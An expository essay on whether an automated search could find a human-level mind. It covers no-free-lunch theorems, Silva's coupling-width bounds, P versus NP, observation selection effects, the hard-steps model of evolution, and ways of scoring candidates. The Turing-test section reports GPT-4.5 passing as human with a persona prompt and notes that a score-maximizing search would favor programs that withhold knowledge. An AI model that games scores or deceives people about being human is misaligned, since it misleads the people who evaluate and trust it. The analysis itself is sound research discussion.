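Penrose's argument from Gödel belongs in the first row, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about the "frame problem" belongs in the second. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. Guerzhoy places the argument by van Rooij and colleagues in the third row.

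The fourth row includes the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which he interprets as likening them to n-gram models. An n-gram model picks the next word based only on the last few, so it can't add two numbers of arbitrary length. Even if the comparison is fair, it is an objection to only one search space, and a search could move to another.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments turn out to be about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, says that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough neural network could probably represent one, so the dispute is whether it would learn one from text. Guerzhoy also finds that even the arguments that can be stated precisely fall far short of proof, usually because too little is known about human thought or because the mathematics covers only the worst case.

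### Why every search needs assumptions

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the "no free lunch" theorems in 1997. They showed that all searches that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. This result can look like a proof that clever searches are pointless.

Averaged over all possible problems, even a search that builds on its worst candidates does as well as evolution. To see why, suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible sets of scores. Whichever candidate a search tests first scores 1 in four of the eight cases. In the four cases where it scores 0, whichever candidate the search tests next scores 1 in two. The first result gives no clue about the second, so no strategy for choosing the next candidate can help.

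Real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. For example, small changes to a good wing usually leave it fairly good. But the theorems do mean that a search gains its advantage from assumptions that suit the problem. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small detectors all over an image, which suits photographs because an edge looks much the same in any part of them.

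Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a suitable bias for learning a whole mind, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible. The theorems also don't establish how much prior knowledge a search needs.

### Searches that see only a score

In the preprint *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) tries to calculate how much extra work a search must do when its only information about a candidate is the candidate's score. Such searches include Levin's search and the usual evolutionary methods. The task is to find a program that generates a given sequence of numbers. The program has a fixed outline with a number of blanks, or fields, and the search must choose one of *d* options for each.

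The amount of computation the search needs depends on what Silva calls the coupling width, κ. In a program that scores badly, a group of fields is coupled if changing only some of them leaves the score exactly the same, while the right change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width is the size of the largest such group. The toy search that got stuck at 3*x* − 1 had a mild version of this problem, since it needed to change two numbers together, although changing either one alone did affect the score.

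Every score is the same until a search changes all κ coupled fields, so the scores can't guide it before then. If each field can take *d* values, there are (*d* − 1)^κ ways to change them all. Silva proves that if only *m* of these are improvements, the number of tests needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to (*d* − 1)^κ / *m*. In his system, a field that selects an operation has 53 alternatives to its starting value. Changing one such field could take up to 53 tests, and changing ten coupled fields could take up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

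He also constructs a family of problems in which the coupling width can vary while everything else stays the same. In this family there are *k* fields, each with two relevant options, divided into blocks of κ. The score rises only when a search completes the next block in order. The smallest possible average number of tests is

1 + (*k*/κ) × (2^κ − 1)/2

The formula is easy to explain. Each block has 2^κ possible settings, so a search makes (2^κ − 1)/2 wrong guesses on average before it finds the right one. There are *k*/κ blocks, and the final, correct program takes one more test. For 60 fields the results are:

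| Coupling width | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 10 | 3,070 |
| 20 | about 1.6 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 60 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

All five rows have the same 2⁶⁰ candidates. At a billion tests a second, the last search would take about 18 years and the first would finish immediately. The number of possible programs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a search is, so the number of programs as long as the human genome proves little by itself.

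Silva also proves an upper limit on the coupling width, based on a graph that links two fields whenever changing one alters how the other affects the score. If the links form a tree, with no loops, the coupling width is at most two. This fits Moravec's point that designers can settle a complicated design in stages if the stages don't depend too much on one another. Nobody has measured the coupling width of a search for a mind, and it would depend on the programming language and the tests.

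### Trading knowledge for search

A search can avoid much of this work if it does more than read scores. In another of Silva's examples, a program doubles a number at each step and then subtracts either 0 or 1, and the search has to find the right subtractions. If the program starts from 5 and subtracts 1, 1 and 0, it gets 9, then 17, then 34. Without any subtraction it would have reached 40. The difference is 6, or 110 in binary, whose digits are the three subtractions in order.

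The difficulty of the search in this example depends on what it can observe. Anyone who looks at the output can work out the whole program with a little arithmetic, but a search that learns only whether the output is right has to guess. For a program with 60 steps, it would need almost 6 × 10¹⁷ tests on average. If the score measured how far the output was from the target, one test would be enough.

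Silva's most ambitious result is a conservation law for knowledge and search. A designer can use knowledge about a problem to re-encode it so that fewer fields are coupled. Under certain conditions, Silva proves that

*K*(re-encoding) + log₂(tests) ≥ [log₂(*d* − 1) / log₂ *d*] × *K*(*s*) − O(log *N*)

*K*(*s*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence *s*, and *K*(re-encoding) is the length of the shortest description of the designer's contribution. The number of tests is the worst case. The last term is a comparatively small correction for a sequence of *N* numbers. The fraction in brackets is 0.995 for Silva's system, so it has little effect.

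Each bit of knowledge can at most halve the number of tests. For a 300-bit program, knowledge and search must together supply about 299 bits, ignoring the correction. A designer who supplied 239 bits would still leave about 2⁶⁰ tests in the worst case. Without any help, the lower bound is close to the time Levin's search would take, apart from the time needed to run the programs.

If the law applied to minds, a search could supply perhaps 80 or 100 of the 80 million bits in Baum's estimate, and the rest would have to come from knowledge. A search that starts from scratch would therefore be very unlikely to succeed. But the law applies only under strict conditions. The score must indicate only whether the entire sequence is right, so that a program with one mistake scores no better than any other failure. There must be exactly one correct program in the search space, and describing it must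 take as many bits as picking a candidate at random. The re-encoding must also preserve the score and the way the fields are coupled.

A search for a mind would fail to meet at least two of these conditions. Many different programs could be human-equivalent, just as many different people are, and a program that has learned arithmetic but not French could earn a partial score. The lower bound based on coupling width requires none of these conditions, but it describes the worst case for a given width and applies only to searches that use nothing but scores. Gradient descent also uses slopes, and a language model can use a failed program and its error messages, which contain far more information than a score.

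Kolmogorov made a similar objection in the 1950s. According to Levin, the mathematician Sergey Yablonsky thought he had proved that certain problems required an exhaustive search, and Kolmogorov replied that the proof considered only one type of algorithm. Kolmogorov then challenged a seminar with the problem of multiplying long numbers. Everyone assumed that the work had to grow with the square of the number of digits, but Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method. It cuts the work of multiplying two numbers of a million digits each from about 10¹² steps to a few billion.

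Silva does have a result that covers every efficient method, but it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. If such functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all the sequences in some family, even though each sequence has a short, fast program. Like van Rooij's theorem, this result leaves open whether minds have anything in common with the hard cases.

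Silva also built a search system, called OMNIS, which partly deduces programs from the data. Given ten minutes per sequence on an Apple M2 computer, it found programs that both compressed the data and predicted unseen terms for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. Many of the sequences were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. The longest programs it found had 117 bits, and Levin's search would have needed more than 10³⁵ steps to reach them. OMNIS avoided this by covering only the families of programs it was built to handle. Silva's proofs are recent and have had less scrutiny than the older results, and he reports that he used Claude to help develop and check them.

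### If P equals NP

Van Rooij's theorem and the result about one-way functions both depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The best-known open question of this kind is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought the two classes differ.

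In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that computer scientists might turn out to live in. In the one he called "Algorithmica", P equals NP, and finding a program that fits a set of examples would be a problem with a polynomial-time solution. A search could build the program one bit at a time:

1. Ask whether any program of at most *K* bits gives the right answers on all the examples within a fixed number of steps. This question is in NP, because a computer could check such a program by running it.
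2. If the answer is yes, ask whether one of those programs starts with 0. If so, keep the 0, and otherwise write 1.
3. Ask the same about the second bit, and continue to the end.

For a program of 80 million bits, this takes roughly 80 million questions instead of 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the examples far outnumbered the program's bits, the resulting program would almost certainly also do well on new examples from the same source. Dr Ingenia could then solve AI-by-Learning efficiently, whatever the source of her data.

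Even if P equals NP, the search might take a long time. A running time of *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but for *n* = 10 it is already 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Checking one candidate program could also mean running it through years of learning, and the searcher would need examples that covered everything the program should do. The searcher would also need a general polynomial-time method for the search. Levin's search would eventually discover one if P equals NP, but the constant factor in its running time could be enormous.

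Conversely, sceptics need more than the assumption that P and NP differ. In another of Impagliazzo's worlds, "Heuristica", hard cases of NP problems exist but people almost never meet them. In "Pessiland", NP problems are hard even on average, but one-way functions don't exist, and efficient methods might still handle many learning tasks in typical cases. Guerzhoy goes further and argues that anyone who thinks physical processes produced human minds may be begging the question by assuming that P and NP differ. This argument depends on what human evolution shows.

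Some of the obstacles would remain even in Algorithmica. Silva's bound for searches that see only scores counts how many candidates they must test, so faster calculation between tests doesn't reduce it. Gradient descent has a similar weakness, which the Alignment Forum post *The subset parity learning problem* describes as independent of P versus NP. For example, suppose there are 60 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. Any wrong guess about the group, however close, predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, so the slopes give gradient descent almost no information about how to improve the guess. Yet about 70 random examples are nearly always enough to find the group by solving simultaneous equations, whether or not P equals NP.

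## Whether human evolution shows that the search is easy

Mathematics does not rule out a feasible search for a human-equivalent program, but it does not show that such a search exists. The most direct evidence that one does is that evolution produced human minds, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much luck that took.

### Looking back from a planet where it worked

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as they would if it did so on most planets with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places where observers evolved.

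The figure of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is deliberately extreme. The observable universe has far too few planets for such an event to be likely even once, so the whole universe would have to be vastly larger. But odds of one in a trillion would raise the same problem and would still be bad enough for anyone hoping to repeat evolution on a computer.

The problem doesn't affect every evolved ability. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. A species could wonder about its origins on a planet where sonar never evolved. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on such a planet, so the fact that we don't is evidence that sonar isn't that hard to evolve. Human intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because nobody could have observed its absence.

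### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this effect, and the two leading approaches give very different answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers in some group you belong to, called your reference class. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the further assumption that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

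Suppose a billion planets have life, and you start out thinking two hypotheses equally likely. On the easy hypothesis, one in ten of these planets produces a civilisation, and on the hard hypothesis, one in a million does. Suppose also that all civilisations have the same number of members.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Share of their members who find that evolution succeeded at home | 100% | 100% |
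| Odds under SSA | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under SIA | 100,000 | 1 |

If the reference class is members of civilisations, SSA leaves the odds even, because what you observe is certain under both hypotheses. SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in your position if it were true, so the easy hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one.

The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class included every animal on all billion planets, civilised beings would be a far larger share of it under the easy hypothesis, so finding yourself among them would favour that hypothesis too. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class.

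Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look sensible. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random telephone number if heads and 100 if tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. A critic can answer that you existed before the call and might not have received one, whereas people don't exist before they have a chance of being born.

SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In Shulman and Bostrom's original comparison, it favours easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who followed SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy. Anyone who follows SIA and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one.

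The self-indication assumption (SIA) counts only observers who see what we see, so it does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would arise as late as ours, and older ones might have settled the Earth before we evolved. SIA therefore favours evolution that is fairly reliable but slow, or some obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading. If simulated observers could vastly outnumber the rest, SIA also greatly raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation.

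If SIA is right, we can largely dismiss the possibility that intelligence is hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom regard the choice between SIA and SSA as unsettled, so they also look for evidence that would be useful to someone who accepts only SSA.

### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect guarantees only that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once in the history that led to us. So when separate lineages evolve the same ability (convergent evolution), the repetition is evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

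Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools independently of humans. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Crows are more closely related to us, and Shulman and Bostrom mention one named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants also use tools and have some sense of number.

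Birds are especially informative because biologists know a lot about their brains. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots match chimpanzees on cognitive tests, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago, and then separately evolved four features that may be needed for complex thought, including a region that works like the prefrontal cortex and many neurons that combine information from different sources.

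But similar circuits could be inherited from that ancestor. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by comparing developing chicks, geckos and mice. They recorded when and where neurons formed for several sensory circuits in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals. They also recorded which genes were active in those neurons. Neurons that do corresponding jobs formed at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways.

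The broader conclusion in the title of Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than the title suggests. The team studied circuits that process sensations, not the ones crows use to solve problems. The way embryos build an organ can also change over millions of years while the organ stays much the same, so a difference in development doesn't prove a separate origin.

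The independence is also only partial. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird neurons, including some in the hippocampus, have patterns of gene activity like those of mammalian neurons. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that biologists still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond in different vertebrates. In one model, all vertebrates inherited the same four divisions.

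The differences between bird and mammal brains may be the most encouraging evidence for a search. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in birds' sensory areas that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, but birds don't have this structure in the rest of the pallium. If crows can reason without a cortex, at least two quite different designs can produce reasoning, so workable designs are probably not extremely rare.

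### What clever animals leave open

One objection is that animal intelligence may not scale up. Chess programs beat every human player, but making one bigger doesn't turn it into a general thinker. Crow and octopus brains might likewise rely on methods that work well only up to a point.

The ancestors that these animals share with us could also have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out that eyes evolved many times, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, including PAX6 (the fly's version is the *ey* gene mentioned earlier). Nervous systems may have evolved only once, although some biologists think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. If the first neurons happened to have some rare property that let brains grow more capable, every clever animal would have inherited it.

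Luck in the environment matters much less. The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago may have helped both mammals and birds to evolve bigger brains, but an automated search wouldn't depend on such an event. Luck in the design of neurons is a problem only if artificial neurons lack the property that evolution found by luck.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This suggests less than it seems to about how hard such intelligence is to evolve, because humans now occupy that niche and have outlasted all their closest relatives. If the first technological species usually prevents a second from evolving, most such species will be alone, however easily they evolved. Even so, the repeated evolution of crow-level intelligence shows little about how hard it is to get from that level to the human one.

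### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution is a separate source of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear was roughly the same as the time the Earth would remain habitable. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of a star. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than was available, we would probably have appeared earlier. If it typically took much longer, it would almost always fail to evolve in time, and the rare successes would often come quite late. Carter thought the second explanation was more likely.

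He proposed that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than the planet's habitable life. A step can't begin until the previous one is complete, and it then has the same small chance of happening each year. The model predicts that on planets where all the steps succeed, they will on average be equally far apart, even if some are far harder than others.

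Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. A burglar has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Nearly every burglar fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the two easy locks took 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the others took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times don't show which of those three locks was hardest. Even if one lock took a million years on average, a successful burglar would have opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

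Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives a simple formula for the prediction. If a planet is habitable for a time *t* and there are *n* hard steps, the average time of step *m* is

*m* × *t* / (*n* + 1)

The *n* hard steps fall in time like random points on a line, dividing it into *n* + 1 parts of equal average length. The last part is the time left after the final step, so the number of hard steps should be roughly the time already elapsed divided by the time left.

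*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) explains that a longer future for life on Earth implies proportionally fewer hard steps. With 4.5 billion years elapsed and 1 billion left, the estimate is four or five. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years in all, which gives about one. Recent estimates of the time left run as high as 1.9 billion years, which gives two or three.

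The model also limits how much luck human evolution could have involved. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the habitable period. With *n* hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes that early is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps but about 2 in 10 billion for 100. A long series of lucky accidents would almost certainly have finished much closer to the end of that period.

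The period of recent human evolution is too short to contain many hard steps. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago, which is little more than a thousandth of the Earth's history. If there were five hard steps and the origin of humans was the last, the chance that any of the other four also happened in those 6 million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split.

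But one hard step may be enough to defeat the argument from evolution. The model limits the number of hard steps but doesn't limit how improbable each one was. A single step between apes and humans could have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the timing would look the same. Carter himself suggested two hard steps: the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

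### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It starts with five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This fairly even spacing seems to fit the hard-steps model.

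Each of these events seems to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for thinking that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues give several other explanations for this. One is that earlier or later examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For instance, the ancestors of plants turned a captured bacterium into a permanent structure for photosynthesis, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants had done this. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would not know about them.

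The first organisms to make a breakthrough may also stop others from repeating it. They can occupy the niche, or change the environment so that it can't happen again. Photosynthesis added oxygen to the atmosphere, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Humans may have done something similar by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

If the steps were not improbable, something else must explain why humans took so long to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that the environment could not support them earlier. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 9% of the Earth's history. Making fire takes even more oxygen. Carter had treated the Earth as habitable for humans from the start.

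The team does not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Robin Hanson accepts that each step might have had to wait for the right conditions, but objects that this does not explain why the gaps between the steps are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left. He adds that if intelligence evolved easily, the universe should not look so empty.

The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The model predicts equal gaps on average, but the gaps on any one planet would usually be uneven. Among four random gaps, the average length of the longest is about eight times the average length of the shortest. The candidates are more evenly spaced than that, perhaps partly because researchers preferred well-spaced ones.

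Watson combines the two explanations. He keeps the hard steps but adds long delays while each one changes the planet, such as the roughly half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, his best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three, including the origin of humans.

Most of this dispute matters little to a search for a mind, since computers don't need photosynthesis or cells with a nucleus. The step from clever animals to humans does matter, but there is little evidence about it. Mills and colleagues point out that other animals have nearly every ingredient of human intelligence to some degree. Watson replies that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, yet only one seems to have. Even using the oxygen dates from Mills and colleagues,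 animals had about 400 million years to produce one.

Human intelligence may have taken a long time to evolve because the right brain design is hard to find. Another possible reason is that the benefits of a large brain rarely outweigh its drawbacks, so natural selection seldom favored steps toward one. A search that selects for intelligence would avoid the second problem but not the first.

### Correcting the evolution anchor for luck

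Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument from evolution. SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support, because convergent evolution and timing rule out many ways it could have been hard. Their conclusion is fair for the period from the first nervous systems to animals like crows. It is too generous for the last step, to human intelligence, because there is no convergence there and the timing allows one hard step of any difficulty.

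Luck also affects the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to find a human-equivalent program. The estimate assumes that a search would need as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. If evolution produces a human-equivalent mind on only one planet in a million, a search that repeated evolution might need a million times as much.

Hanson estimates that civilisations which spread visibly through space arise about once per million galaxies. A large galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so if each star had one planet, about one planet in 10¹⁷ would produce such a civilisation. The simplest correction would multiply the evolution anchor by that number. The right multiplier for intelligence could be much smaller, since many planets never have life and many civilisations may never spread.

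People discussing Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have suggested a smaller correction. In the hard-steps model, one long run is much better than many short ones, because the chance of completing *n* steps in a short time is proportional to the *n*th power of that time. With five steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times as likely, whereas doubling the number of planets only doubles the expected number of successes.

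| Hard steps, all equally hard | How much longer one run must be to make success 10¹⁷ times as likely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁷ times |
| 2 | about 300 million times |
| 5 | about 2,500 times |

The smaller corrections depend on the steps being equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, the correction is close to 10¹⁷ however many other steps there are. Hanson's locks show that we can't tell from the timing which case we are in. The correction could also disappear if the hard steps were ones a computer can skip, such as the origin of life.

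Another advantage of a computer search over separate planets is that when one run completes a hard step, every other run can continue from a copy of the result. The total work is then closer to the sum of the work for each step, whereas each planet must be lucky at every step. But the search would need to detect that the step was valuable, which may be difficult if the benefits appear only much later.

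These calculations give a correction of zero to 17 orders of magnitude, or more if Hanson's estimate is too optimistic. The evolution anchor is therefore a safe upper limit only if we have some other reason to think that Earth was fairly typical.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy uses the success of evolution against sceptics who think that producing human-level systems is intractable. He argues that if they also believe physical processes produced human beings, they must accept one of two conclusions. Either P equals NP, so problems that look intractable are not, or human evolution was exponentially unlikely, with its improbability perhaps hidden by a selection effect. Few computer scientists think that P equals NP, but he finds it easier to believe than such luck.

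The argument has a gap, because intractability is about how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and evolution produced humans once, at one size. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is intractable, but when *n* is 40 it needs only about a trillion steps, which a laptop can complete in minutes. With Baum's upper figure of 10⁴⁰ creatures, evolution had enough trials to solve such a problem for *n* up to about 130. So even if finding a mind is intractable in the technical sense, evolution could have found one with a whole planet and a billion years, without P equaling NP or Earth being especially lucky.

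Guerzhoy could try to describe a series of problems of growing size, such as producing the brain of a worm, a fish, a monkey and then a human. If the amount of search needed grew slowly along the series, that would be some evidence that the search is tractable. But nobody has a measure of size for these problems, and a slowly growing exponential could fit four points as well as a polynomial could.

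Finding a mind could also be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. Guerzhoy made this point against the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues. They could accept that evolution produced minds and still keep their theorem, because it concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution produced human minds without such examples.

P equalling NP would not explain how evolution succeeded either, because it would mean that a fast general method exists, not that mutation and selection use it. Guerzhoy finds the alternative, extraordinary luck, very implausible, but the selection effect could conceal such luck. SIA gives a strong reason to reject the luck explanation, but SSA may not.

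A weaker version of the argument still holds without relying on P or NP. Anyone who says that no physical search could find a human mind with realistic resources has to explain how evolution did. The explanation could be luck, the enormous resources of a planet, or something natural selection had that a computer search would lack. All are possible, but each is a claim about evolution that needs its own evidence.

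### Findings that would change the odds

Evidence that nervous systems evolved more than once would most strengthen the case that the search is easy, because it would rule out much of the luck that all clever animals might share. Archaeological evidence that Neanderthals developed language or advanced technology independently, rather than inheriting the ability from an ancestor they shared with us, would also help. Signs of another civilisation nearby would rule out the most extreme kinds of luck.

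Sceptics would have a stronger case if geneticists found that the human brain depended on many mutations that were useless until all of them were present. Such mutations would be a biological version of the coupled fields in Silva's programs, and would make the last step a matter of chance. Their case would also be stronger if the brains of crows and octopuses turned out to use methods that stop improving as brains get larger.

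Astronomers may be the first to settle part of the dispute about hard steps. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly find no planets with oxygen-rich air produced by photosynthesis, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common. Oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of such a planet, but oxygen alone would not be conclusive, since some planets can produce it without life. For judging how hard the search is, finding these planets would matter less than finding a second origin of neurons, because it would show only that photosynthesis is easy to evolve.

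## How a search could tell that it had succeeded

Animals with useful brains left more descendants, so evolution could produce minds without anyone deciding which brains were intelligent. People running an automated search would have to write a rule for scoring programs, and the search would find whatever scored highly under that rule.

Skaba contrasts this with a search for a faster way to factor large numbers. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, but nobody knows an equivalent check for general intelligence.

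Scoring has to be fast, because the search scores every candidate. A million five-minute conversations with a human judge would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work. The score also has to be hard to cheat, since a search keeps any program that scores well, whatever the reason. And it has to distinguish between candidates that are still far from success, so that a slightly better one usually gets a slightly better score. Checking a factorization by multiplying the factors is quick and impossible to cheat, but it gives no partial credit. A search that relies on such a check faces the worst kind of coupling, where the score doesn't improve until every part is right.

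These requirements conflict. A long and varied exam is harder to pass without the ability it is supposed to measure, but it takes more computation to run. Partial credit gives a program more ways to earn points without that ability.

### Dobrev's exam for programs

In *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2004) proposed a search that would test every program in turn. He defined artificial intelligence as a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world. The program starts out knowing nothing, like Turing's child machine, so a newborn baby counts as intelligent under his definition.

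A world in this sense has a set of states, a starting state and two functions. World(*s*, *d*) is the next state if the program does *d* in state *s*, and View(*s*) is what the program can observe in *s*. Some observations count as good and others as bad, and the score for a life is the number of good ones minus the number of bad ones.

The search works as follows:

1. Take the programs in order of length, shortest first.
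2. Run each one in several artificial worlds that people have written, and give it time to learn.
3. Check whether it then does well enough, for example by winning at least nine times for every loss over the next hundred steps.
4. Stop at the first program that passes in every world.

Dobrev allows only worlds that are simple enough for a person and in which no mistake is fatal. He calls the search useless in practice because there are far too many programs to try, which is also the problem with Levin's search.

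Dobrev also worried about cheating, because for any finite set of worlds, somebody could write a program that passes by handling exactly those worlds. He compares such a program to a student who has learned the answers by heart, and calls such students "crammers". His solution is to use many varied worlds and accept the shortest program that passes. A crammer program needs a separate recipe for each world, so with enough worlds it should be longer than a program that can learn.

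The exam might need many worlds. If each recipe takes 1,000 bits and the real learner takes 80 million (Baum's figure for the program in human DNA), the crammer is shorter until the exam has 80,000 worlds. If the learner were simpler, the exam would need fewer.

However, choosing the shortest program doesn't fix an exam that is too narrow. If every world in the exam is a board game, a program that can learn only board games will pass, and it will probably be shorter than one that can also learn French. The search stops at the first program that passes, whether or not it can do anything else. Real searches also don't try programs in order of length, so they lose the protection that this order gives against programs that memorize answers.

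### Passing as a person

Turing's test avoids the problem of choosing worlds, in principle, because a judge can ask about anything. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

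| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts and seven language models, so even a very small search found a large improvement.

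They argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the program had to seem more human than a real person in each game. They also point out that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Both replies support the claim that these systems can pass as human in a short conversation. But a search for a mind needs a score that rises with ability, and the score from this test often doesn't.

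Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they picked a witness as human because it didn't know something, they were unusually likely to be right, so a search that maximised this score would favour programs that withhold knowledge. The score is also uninformative at both the low and high ends. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some judges thought no AI would be so rude. At the high end, two real people competing with each other would average 50%, so a program that scores 73% is matching what judges expect of people, and further gains don't make it more like a person.

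Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness rather than intelligence. They suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts, all of which would make the test harder to cheat but more expensive.

### Predicting what people choose

Records of human behaviour are more practical than judges because a search can reuse them. Binz, Akata and colleagues used such records to train a model called Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points they win. The team then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the text before it.

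The score was the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. The score takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, so gradient descent can minimize it. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model's size.

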